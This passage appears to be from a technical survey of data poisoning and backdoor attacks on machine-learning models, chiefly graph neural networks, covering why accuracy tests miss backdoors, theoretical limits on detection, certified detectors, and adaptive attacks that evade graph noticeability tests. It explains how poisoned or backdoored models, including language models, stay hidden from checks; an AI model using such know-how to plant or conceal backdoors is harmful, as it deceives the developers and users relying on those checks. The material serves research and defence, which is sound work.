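The locality argument also stops holding when an attacker makes many edits. If each edit can affect 34 papers, 80 edits could affect the whole network, and that is an attack rate of only 1.5%. At a rate of 5%, we can't conclude that overall accuracy will hold just because each edit has a local effect.

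Finally, locality assumes that the parameters stay fixed, as they do when an attacker manipulates the input of a trained model. If the attacker alters the graph before training, the edits change the parameters, which the network applies to every node. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) examined where Mettack, a training-time attack, places its edits. When the global attack rate reached 20%, the local rate among the training nodes exceeded 100%, meaning Mettack altered more edges there than had originally existed. Edits near labeled nodes directly affect the training loss, and through the parameters they can affect predictions anywhere in the graph.

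### Behavior that the test set never triggers

An accuracy test measures a model's performance only on the test inputs. If none of them contains the trigger, a backdoor of any strength can be present without lowering the measured accuracy.

Peinemann and colleagues prove an extreme case for linear models. For example, a pixel may be black, with value 0, in every clean image. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so this pixel adds nothing to a clean image's score, whatever its weight. A poisoned sample that uses only this pixel affects only that weight. The poisoned and clean models then give identical predictions on all clean images, but making the pixel bright enough can reverse the poisoned model's prediction.

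Their theorem concerns one poisoned sample, but the arithmetic would be the same for a thousand samples that used only that pixel. Accuracy is preserved in this case entirely because the poisoning is specific to that pixel. In a neural network, the ordinary task and the planted behavior share parameters, so they are at best approximately separate. Hu and colleagues' poisoned language models had nearly unchanged benchmark scores, which suggests that approximate separation can be enough to preserve normal accuracy.

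A backdoor lowers normal accuracy when ordinary inputs contain the trigger, or when learning the backdoor disturbs the model's behavior on other inputs. Backdoor attacks on vertical federated learning have reduced clean accuracy by up to 50.5 points in benchmark tests, so attackers can't assume that a backdoor will affect only the inputs they target. Accuracy also drops if the targeted inputs are a normal part of the task. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) includes a backdoor that makes a model read the handwritten digit 7 as 1. Any test set with sevens in it would reveal this, and the paper describes the attack as not stealthy by definition.

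### Separating smallness from specificity

Other experiments in *SparseFed*, which introduced a defense for horizontal federated learning, allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Panda and colleagues simulated 10,000 devices with five training images each. The attackers gave wrong labels to some ordinary test images and tried to make the shared model learn those labels. Without an attack, the model classified 90.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

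The targets came from the test set, so part of the drop in accuracy was automatic. Flipping 500 of 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by up to five points even if nothing else changes. The last two columns below separate this part from the remaining damage, using the number of targets the attackers actually flipped.

| Dishonest devices | Targeted images | Test accuracy | Drop (points) | Drop from flipped targets, at most | Other damage, at least |
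|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 78.0% | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 69.8% | 20.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 31.1% | 58.9 | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 83.3% | 6.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 88.4% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With 100 dishonest devices, attacking more targets did more damage, including to accuracy on images that nobody had targeted. A likely reason is that the targets were ordinary pictures, with no trigger to distinguish them from other images. A model that learns to call one plane a bird will probably misjudge similar planes too.

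In the two rows with 500 targets, ten devices flipped nearly as many targets as 100 did but caused about a quarter as much other damage. Reducing the targets from 500 to 50, still with ten devices, removed most of the accuracy loss that came directly from the flipped targets. So making the attack smaller and making it more specific both preserved accuracy in these experiments. The comparison is rough because it covers only a few settings, on one dataset and a model without defenses.

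In a separate test with 200 dishonest devices, Panda and colleagues excluded the 500 targets when measuring accuracy. Accuracy still fell by 7.1 points when the server capped the length of each update, and the attack succeeded on every target. They took this to confirm that the attack had an element of stealth, partly because the losses were spread evenly across the classes. But a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would surely notice a seven-point loss.

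### Attacks on a single input

The most specific attack has one target. If it flips one prediction in a test set of 10,000, accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points. That is less than the variation of about 0.1 points that Panda and colleagues saw between training runs with no attack.

Small changes to training data can change a model's prediction much more reliably for some inputs than for others, a difference that average success rates hide. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model assign each of 100 test images of planes to each of nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The attack altered 1% of the training images by amounts too faint for people to see and left their labels correct. It succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it worked in every run for 58.67% of the combinations of image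 and class, and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44% of them.

Xu and colleagues could often predict the difference without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the plane images that the models classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on those they classified correctly least often. Some of the easy successes had little to do with the poison, because in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, across all ten classes, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted.

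The choice of target affected the attack's success more than the poison rate did. On a group of hard targets, raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. At a poison rate of just 0.1%, the attack succeeded 66.2% of the time on easy pictures of dogs and 26.3% of the time on hard ones.

This resembles the stability argument, in which only inputs near the boundary can change sides, but the model's final confidence was a poor measure of how near an input was to the boundary. In one comparison, the final models were slightly more confident about the planes that were easier to poison. The record over training also had limits. It didn't consistently predict which targets were hard to poison on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues suspect that training was too unsettled to give a clear record.

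### What an accuracy check can reveal

An accuracy check works well against broad damage, provided the developer has a trustworthy baseline. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, chance in the choice of images produces a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 points. Losses of 7 or 12 points stand out clearly, and even 400 images, with a standard error of 1.5 points, would normally expose them. A larger test set doesn't help much against an attack on one input, because that input's share of the total shrinks as the set grows.

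Developers can learn more from the accuracy check by looking at individual predictions as well as the total. Xu and colleagues recommend identifying the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protecting them further, such as with a manual review or a comparison between several models. This is practical when the developer knows which inputs matter, such as the insurer's largest clients, and has the resources for the extra training runs. The recommendation doesn't extend to backdoors, which Xu and colleagues excluded because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the trigger. An accuracy test can catch a backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger, which normally only the attacker knows.

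## Why small changes are hard to detect

If an accuracy test can't reveal a backdoor, a defender has to look for the altered samples. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) works out how well the best possible inspection could do.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Imagine a fair coin toss. On heads, the defender receives $N$ clean training samples. On tails, an attacker has replaced some of them. The defender has to decide which of the two happened, and someone who guesses is wrong half the time. However clever the method,

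$$\Pr(\text{error}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

$P_0$ is the probability distribution of clean samples, and $P_b$ is that of altered samples. Each of the $N$ samples in the poisoned dataset is altered with probability $\gamma$, so the expected number of altered samples is $\gamma N$. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a sample is equally likely to be clean or altered and the distance is 0.02, a defender who knows both distributions can classify it correctly at most 51% of the time.

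The best possible detector errs with probability $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}D$, where $D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of a whole clean dataset and a whole poisoned one. A single draw from the poisoned dataset is usually clean, so its distribution differs from $P_0$ by only $\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$. Over $N$ independent draws, the distance grows by at most a factor of $N$, so $D \le N\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$.

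Take $N = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, which means about ten altered samples. If the distance is 0.02, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{10}{2} \times 0.02 = 0.4$$

so no detector errs less than 40% of the time, even if the defender knows exactly how the attacker alters samples.

If the distance is 1, clean and altered samples never look alike, and the formula gives −4.5, which rules out nothing. For example, every altered email might contain a word that no clean email contains. A defender who knows the word needs to find only one such email, and errs only if the coin landed tails and the attacker happened to alter nothing. The probability of that is $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00002. The poison rate is the same in both cases, but the defender almost always detects an attack with about ten conspicuous samples.

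The bound multiplies the number of altered samples by how distinct each one is, so it is the same 40% for one sample altered at a distance of 0.2 as for ten at 0.02. Altering fewer samples therefore helps an attacker hide only if the attack still works without making each one much more distinct. In Peinemann and colleagues' proof, the single poisoned sample does have to be much more distinct.

The bound is only a floor, and at ten altered samples it drops to zero once the distance reaches 0.1. Detection can remain hard well above that. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a case in which every item has a score. Clean scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and altered scores follow the same curve shifted up by $\mu$. If a fraction $n^{-\beta}$ of $n$ items is altered, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 3/4, reliable detection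 requires a shift of more than

$$\mu = \sqrt{2\left(\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\ln n}$$

If ten of 10,000 items are altered, $\beta$ is 3/4 and the shift is about 2.1 standard deviations, a total variation distance of about 0.7. The formula describes very large datasets, so it is approximate here. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for a much wider range of distributions.

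Altered samples are also harder to detect among more clean data. Pichler and colleagues' bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the expected number of altered samples. If the same ten items are among a million, Donoho and Jin's boundary (which uses a slightly different formula for such rare items) rises to about 3.1 standard deviations.

Both results assume independent samples. Graph edges are not independent of each other, so neither result applies directly to tests on graph statistics.

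### What the defender knows about the attack

Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector, which differ in the information available to them.

| Type | Object of inspection | Information about clean data | Information about altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trained model | A set of clean samples | None |
| 1 | Training data | A set of clean samples | None |
| 2 | Training data | The exact distribution $P_0$ | None |
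| 3 | Training data | The exact distribution $P_0$ | The exact distribution $P_b$ |

A detector can always ignore extra information, and anyone with the training data can train the model, so each type of detector can do at least as well as those above it. The bound holds for Type 3, so it holds for all four.

Their impossibility theorem concerns Type 2 and holds even when altered samples must be very different from clean ones, with a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$ for some small $\beta$ such as 0.001 (this $\beta$ is unrelated to Donoho and Jin's). If there are infinitely many possible samples, every Type 2 detector does no better than guessing for some clean distribution and some attack. The same follows for Types 0 and 1, however many clean samples the defender collects.

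The proof uses a secret list. Let the clean data be spread evenly over $K$ possible samples. The attacker picks $M$ of them at random, where $M$ is at most $\beta K$, and draws every altered sample from this list. The two distributions hardly overlap, because the list covers at most 0.1% of the possible samples. But each sample on the list could just as well be a clean one. Without the list, the defender can notice only that some samples repeat, and if $M$ is much larger than $N^2$ they almost never do. For some choice of list, the error probability is at least

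$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{N^2}{M-N}\right)$$

With 10,000 training samples and a list of 10 billion, this is 0.495. The argument works even if the attacker has replaced the entire dataset.

When the number of possible samples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. For an error probability of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$, a Type 2 detector needs at least $10^{3697}$ samples on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, and about $10^9$ on Adult, a table of census records. On Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only in the tens. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection always works if there are few enough possible samples and enough data. Their detector counts how often each possible sample occurs and compares the counts with the frequencies expected under $P_0$.

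These results apply to an unrealistic worst case in which every possible image is equally likely, so nearly all clean images would be random static. The theorem also doesn't require the attack to succeed. Samples from the secret list look like clean data to a learning algorithm too, so training on them would probably not plant a backdoor.

Pichler and colleagues construct an effective, hidden attack on a toy dataset of 150 points. The attacker replaces about half of the points and shifts the boundary between the classes, but a standard statistical test does not detect the change (p = 0.24). The test checks the data along only one direction, however, and the attacker knows which one. They state that detection can work in specific scenarios, cite published methods that succeed, and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attack or the data.

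In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion with real photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, without changing the labels. Models trained on the result tended to classify other images as cats when someone added a hat. Someone looking only at such a dataset couldn't tell whether an attacker had added the hats or people often photographed cats wearing them. Some triggers arise without an attacker. For example, a model trained on the original ImageNet data can predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to an image.

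Every defense therefore relies on an assumption about the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how each assumption can fail. Some defenses assume that poisoned samples form a separate group in the model's internal representation, which an adaptive attacker can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned samples doesn't help the model on clean ones, but an attacker can choose correctly labeled poisoned samples that do help.

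"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's outputs most. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor. To illustrate this, the researchers added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to measure how the output changed with the number of training images containing the square. The assumption is useful because an attacker can't easily violate it without weakening the attack. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so finding one doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data.

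The same difficulty arises when engineers use recorded measurements to design a controller for a machine. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that if an attacker can rewrite part of the record, any detector that accepts some clean dataset also accepts some poisoned one, because the poisoned record of one machine can match the clean record of another. Engineers who know how the sensors relate to the machine's state can detect some attacks by checking whether the measurements agree.

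Detection also becomes easier if the attacker can't choose the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyzes a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends essentially on how flexible the model class is, measured by the same $d$ as in Chornomaz and colleagues' result on targeted poisoning. With limited computing power, the defender can win for any efficiently learnable class of models, but for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, the attacker can use cryptography to hide the backdoor.

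### Datasets, samples and models

Analysts can sometimes easily tell that a dataset contains altered samples but have no way to tell which ones. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million scores and shifted 0.1% of them up by two standard deviations. Their test compares the number of scores above each threshold with the number expected by chance. Its results for datasets with shifted scores were well separated from its results for datasets without any.

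In a clean dataset, about 1,350 of the million scores exceed a threshold of 3, with a standard deviation of about 37. When the dataset includes 1,000 shifted scores, that number rises to about 1,507. The increase of 157 is more than four standard deviations, so the defender can be confident that something is wrong. But only about 159 of those 1,507 scores are shifted, and deleting all 1,507 would leave about 841 of the 1,000 shifted scores in place.

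Someone who downloads a finished model may not have access to its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines two levels of secrecy for backdoors in such models. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody without the attacker's key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from one trained honestly. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient method can tell the two models apart, even from their parameters.

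Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result, which holds however much computing power the defender has. The first layer of the networks they consider compresses $n$ input values into $m$ by multiplying them by a fixed table of random numbers. The attacker generates this table so that one secret change to any input barely changes the output. Even when the defender can see every parameter, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If that distance is 0.1, the best test of a single model errs at least 45% of the time.

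This attacker controls the training process and leaves the training data untouched, so inspecting the data would not reveal the attack. The result holds only if the later layers roughly preserve distances, which ordinary networks don't necessarily do. The backdoor can make different inputs look alike, but it does not produce a label of the attacker's choice.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 samples contains 250 altered ones, and a detector flags 99% of altered samples and 1% of clean ones. It flags about 248 altered samples and 9,997 clean ones:

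$$\frac{248}{10{,}245} \approx 2.4\%$$

Clean samples outnumber altered ones by 4,000 to 1, so 40 of every 41 flags are false alarms, even though the detection rate and the false positive rate both look excellent. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.025%.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flags. Someone cleaning a training set could delete all 10,245 flagged samples, losing 1% of the data and leaving only two or three altered samples. That is often worthwhile, unless the false alarms are mainly rare kinds of samples that the model needs. But 2.4% is hardly usable if a person has to examine each flag or if the flags are grounds for accusing a supplier.

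Extra information can reduce false alarms. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that compares training images with a few examples the defender has already verified as clean or poisoned. In datasets with 250 or 500 poisoned images, it mistakenly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean examples covered the classes evenly. With only two verified poisoned examples, it found most of the poisoned images in three attacks. The defender has to obtain those two examples first, so the method is better suited to cleaning up after a discovered attack than to discovering one.

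Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all backdoor defenses are tested only on backdoored models, so published results often omit the false positive rate for clean models, which are the most common case. A user who downloads a hundred models, only one of them backdoored, needs that rate most, because any of the other 99 could trigger a false alarm.

### Certified detection

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee. The one in *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual poisoned samples before the final training. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then adds random noise to each sample and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger that reliably produces the attacker's label usually still does so under noise, so the probabilities for poisoned samples tend to change little.

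To set the threshold, the defender scores a separate set of $n$ samples known to be clean. With $n = 100$ and a chosen error rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If a new clean sample comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. The general limit on the false positive rate is

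$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

or about 6% here. This part of the guarantee requires no knowledge of the attack, but it is an average over possible calibration sets. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the rate for one particular set of 100 varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

Lin and colleagues also state that the method is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample if the L2 norm of its trigger exceeds a certain threshold. They assume that noise always lowers the predicted probability of the attacker's label, which held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned samples they checked. But their proof only shows that a low score implies a large trigger, not that every large trigger leads to a low score. The claim about detection is therefore weaker than the one about false positives, and the measured results are a better guide to detection.

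Lin and colleagues tested the method against a simple patch trigger with an L2 norm of at least 0.8. They varied the size ratio of the largest class to the smallest, up to 200 (100 for TinyImageNet), because classes in real data are often very uneven in size.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples detected | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.8–100% | 1.2–23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.4–99.9% | 5.9–29.6% |
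| TinyImageNet | 99.3–100% | 2.0–31.2% |
| ImageNet10 | 84.5–96.7% | 11.6–24.6% |

The false positive rate often far exceeded the 6% limit, by more than random variation in the calibration set could explain. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues drew both the calibration and test samples from one pool of 1,000 clean images. The rate stayed between 4.0% and 5.5% for $n = 100$, so the mathematics is sound when its assumption holds. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the preliminary model trains on the samples under inspection but not on the calibration samples, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

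Even the better results include many false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with equal classes, the method detected 98.5% of poisoned samples and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. If 150 of 50,000 images were poisoned, fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct.

Results varied more across ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. When all classes were the same size, the detection rate was between 89.0% and 98.8%. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, it fell as low as 41.5%, though many of the twelve competing defenses then detected almost nothing. In an adaptive test, the attacker used a weaker trigger to make each altered sample less distinct, and detection fell from 99.7% with equal class sizes to 46.5% with the most uneven ones. However, the attacker had to raise the poison rate to 10% for the weaker trigger to work, while 0.3% was enough for the ordinary trigger in other tests.

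A guarantee can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) does this for models that learn from pairs such as images and captions, by applying the same ranking argument to a reference set of poisoned samples. The defender sets the maximum share of poisoned samples that the detector may pass as clean. The guarantee assumes that new poisoned samples come from the same distribution as the reference set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who switches to a different trigger.

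*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) limits how often its method misses poisoned samples or flags clean ones, if the two groups have sufficiently different scores. With 250 poisoned samples of one kind, the chance that the detected share falls more than ten percentage points below its expected minimum is at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. The guarantee covers how well the method separates the samples, but not whether the attack still works after the defender retrains the model.

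## Checking a graph for altered edges and features

An edge has no content of its own, so a defender can judge it only by the nodes it joins and its place in the graph. Most published checks therefore compute a statistic for the whole graph and compare it with the same statistic for a version known to be clean.

### When two graphs look the same

Whether two graphs look the same depends on the statistic used to compare them, and there is no obvious one to choose. For example, six bank accounts could be linked in a ring or as two separate triangles. Every account has two neighbors in both graphs, so counting neighbors shows no difference. Checking whether an account's neighbors are linked to each other shows the largest possible difference, because they never are in the ring and always are in the triangles.

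Researchers also disagree about the purpose of the comparison. Mujkanovic and colleagues treat unnoticeability mainly as a stand-in for the requirement that a node's true label stays the same. If someone changes enough of a paper's citations, the paper may really belong in another field, and a model that puts it there is correct. Jo and colleagues describe one attempt to measure such label changes directly, on synthetic graphs for which the best possible classifier is known, and point out that it would be hard to repeat on real graphs. A defender asks the simpler question of whether anyone has altered the graph.

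### Tests on degrees and clustering

In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. With $\alpha = 2$, nodes with eight neighbors are a quarter as common as nodes with four. The likelihood-ratio test that Zügner and colleagues proposed fits one exponent to the original graph $G$, another to the altered graph $\hat{G}$, and a third to the degrees of both together:

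$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(D_G) + \ell(D_{\hat{G}}) - \ell(D_G \cup D_{\hat{G}})\right]$$

$D$ is a list of degrees, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the best power law fits that list. $\Lambda$ is close to zero if one exponent fits both graphs almost as well as two separate exponents.

A conventional test would set the threshold for $\Lambda$ at 3.84, which only 5% of pairs of independent samples from the same power law would exceed. Zügner and colleagues set it at 0.004, which 95% of such pairs would exceed, because they reasoned that someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a real attack.

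The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't assume a power law. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_G(x) - F_{\hat{G}}(x)\right|$$

For degrees, $F(x)$ is the share of nodes with at most $x$ neighbors. With $n$ nodes in each graph, a gap between the two graphs' $F(x)$ of more than about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ is significant at the 5% level. For Cora's 2,708 papers, that is 3.7 percentage points, or about 100 papers. Each new edge raises the degree of two papers, so an attacker who only adds edges must add at least 50, about 1% of the original number, for the gap to be significant. The threshold is higher for smaller graphs, reaching 19 points at 100 nodes.

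The same test works for clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbors that are linked. A paper with four neighbors has six such pairs, and if three of them are linked, the coefficient is 0.5. A false link to a paper from elsewhere in the graph adds four unlinked pairs, which lowers the coefficient to 0.3.

*Structack* counts an attack as unnoticeable if the degrees and clustering coefficients both pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The table gives its results for Cora, including those for random edges. The Structack version shown links the papers with the fewest neighbors, while Metattack and PGD use a model's gradients to choose edges.

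| Attack on Cora | Largest tested edit rate that passed | Accuracy at an edit rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 83.4% |
| Structack | 0.75% | 78.5% |
| Metattack | 1% | 76.8% |
| Random edges | 2.5% | 80.6% |
| PGD | 7.5% | 75.2% |

The tests detected random edges, which did the least damage, at a lower perturbation rate than they detected PGD, which did the most. On a network of political blogs, the highest rate that passed the tests ranged from 0.2% for Structack to 10% for PGD. A single threshold can therefore be strict or lenient depending on the attack, and passing it is a poor guide to how much damage an attack does.

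All of these tests need the original graph. *Structack* acknowledges that this is impractical for networks that gain and lose edges constantly, because the comparison doesn't account for natural growth. It suggests using models of how graphs grow, or data that record when each edge appeared.

### Similarity between neighbors

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to be similar. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, measure it at a node $u$ by comparing the node's features with the combined features of its neighbors:

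$$h_u = \cos\left(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right)$$

$N(u)$ is the set of node $u$'s neighbors, and $d$ is a node's degree. The cosine is 1 if the two documents' lists of numbers are proportional, and 0 if the documents have no words in common.

Suppose four features record whether a paper contains the words "neuron", "layer", "protein" and "enzyme". Paper A has the features (1, 1, 0, 0). One neighbor has (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other has (1, 0, 0, 0). If all neighbors have the same degree, the weights cancel out and the combined features are (2, 1, 0, 0), so

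$$h_A = \frac{1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.95$$

An attacker now links A to a biology paper with (0, 0, 1, 1). The combined features become (2, 1, 1, 1), and

$$h_A = \frac{1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{7}} = 0.80$$

If A had ten neighbors of each kind, the same edge would lower $h_A$ only from 0.949 to 0.947. A defender can avoid this dilution by comparing the two papers that each edge connects, because A and the biology paper have a similarity of 0 however many other neighbors A has. But genuine neighbors can also have little in common. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, found an average homophily of only 0.18 for clean papers in Cora.

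Chen, Yang and colleagues used homophily to study injection attacks, which add new nodes instead of editing existing ones. They proved that without a defense, injection can do at least as much harm as editing on the same budget, because the attacker can choose the new nodes' features. That freedom also made the attacks conspicuous. Stronger attacks made the injected nodes less similar to their targets, and these nodes formed a separate group of outliers in the graph's homophily distribution. Injection had little or no effect against a defense that ignored links between dissimilar nodes, while edits to existing links still changed some predictions. The proof that such a defense works assumes that all nodes of a class have identical features, which is never true of real data, but the experiments supported its conclusion.

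This advantage depended on attackers ignoring homophily. In the same paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues report that injection attacks designed to preserve it got past these defenses in experiments with 38 defense models on six benchmarks. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) found that this design preserved homophily less well when features were discrete, such as the presence or absence of a word, and introduced an attack that preserved it for both discrete and continuous features. *Devil's Hand* (2025) studied an attack on graph data that users disguise for privacy before sharing, and also found no significant change in homophily after the attack. A normal homophily distribution is therefore no longer good evidence that a graph is clean, although an abnormal one is still a reason to investigate.

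### Attackers who know the tests

Jo and colleagues examined four tests on Cora: a likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily. They compared ordinary PGD attacks with versions adapted to each test, at attack rates from 4% to 20%. The adaptive attacks lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. Their effect on the model's accuracy was at most two percentage points smaller than that of the ordinary attacks. The attacks adapted to the clustering test and the likelihood-ratio test lowered accuracy more than the ordinary attacks did.

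Under adaptive attacks, the tests' scores also stayed near zero until 5% to 12% of the edges had changed, and no test reached significance at the 5% level until more than 10% had changed. On Cora, 10% is about 530 edges. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which every node can draw on information from all the others. On two datasets where the task was to classify whole graphs, changing 2% of the edges by injecting nodes was enough to halve some models' accuracy. The task and data differ from those in Jo and colleagues' experiments, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that an attacker may need to change far fewer than 10% of the edges.

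These tests respond late partly because they treat the two graphs as independent samples, and their thresholds allow for the differences that chance would produce between such samples. But the altered graph is an edited copy of the original, and most of its nodes have exactly the same degree as before, so the attacker can use nearly all of that allowance. The likelihood-ratio test could respond earlier with the threshold of 0.004 that Zügner and colleagues chose, which leaves much less room than the conventional level Jo and colleagues used.

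The experiments are also relevant to an older disagreement over whether attacks should limit changes to the degree distribution. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), Zügner and Günnemann argued that significant changes to it are very likely to be noticed, and limited their attack accordingly. Mujkanovic and colleagues considered this constraint arbitrary. They also objected that the degree distribution has no clear relationship to the labels of individual nodes, and that enforcing the constraint had hardly weakened the attack in the 2019 experiments. By then, Chen, Yang and colleagues had proposed a second constraint, based on homophily.

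Jo and colleagues' results support the practical side of this objection and extend it to clustering and homophily. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the objection. Foth and colleagues limit only the number of edits, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did, while Jo and colleagues looked for a better measure. A defender with access to the original graph has little reason to drop the degree test, since it is easy to run and catches careless attackers.

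### Scoring each edge

Jo and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a model that scores how likely each edge is to belong to the original graph. The model combines three sources of evidence: a graph neural network applied to the graph as given, a second network applied to connections inferred from the data, and a direct measure of how close the two nodes are. It learns how much weight to give each source for each pair of nodes.

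The model learns to distinguish existing edges from random pairs of unconnected nodes, so training doesn't require the original graph or any known attack edges. Some of the existing edges may be false, so each round of training leaves out the edges with the lowest scores. This works to the extent that genuine edges follow a pattern and false ones don't.

Jo and colleagues turn the edge scores into one noticeability score by computing the ROC-AUC with which the edge scores separate altered edges from original ones. ROC-AUC compares ranks, so a few hundred altered edges count as much as a few thousand would. The noticeability score was already considerable at an attack rate of 2%, where the four older measures mostly stayed near zero. Adaptive attacks lowered it too, but by less than they lowered the older measures.

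However, only someone who knows which edges are false can compute this final score, so it is a tool for researchers who evaluate attacks. A defender can use the edge scores, which can be computed from the suspect graph alone.

Jo and colleagues compared the scorer with eleven alternatives, using five attacks on six networks at an attack rate of 10%. Two of the 30 combinations could not run, and the scorer was best in 23 of the other 28. The table compares its ranges of ROC-AUC across the attacks with those of a simple check that uses only the similarity of the two nodes' features.

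| Network | Homophily | Feature similarity alone | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 0.81 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Cora-ML (papers) | 0.79 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89–0.95 |
| LastFMAsia (friendships) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 0.24 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 0.21 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.93–0.98 |

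Feature similarity works reasonably well on the paper and friendship networks, but it performs close to random guessing on the two Wikipedia networks, where genuine links often join dissimilar pages. The learned scorer can use the graph's structure in those two networks.

In three of the five cases where another model outperformed the scorer, the attack was PGD and the better model was based on a simple property: homophily on LastFMAsia, degrees on Chameleon and clustering on Squirrel. None of these properties was reliable across networks. On LastFMAsia, for example, the model based on degrees had a ROC-AUC of 0.25 against PGD, so it usually rated false edges as more normal than genuine ones.

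As with samples, most flags are false alarms when altered edges are rare. If an attacker adds 53 edges to Cora's 5,278, a detector with a ROC-AUC of about 0.87 could realistically be set to flag 80% of the added edges and 20% of the genuine ones. It would then flag about 42 added edges and 1,056 genuine ones.

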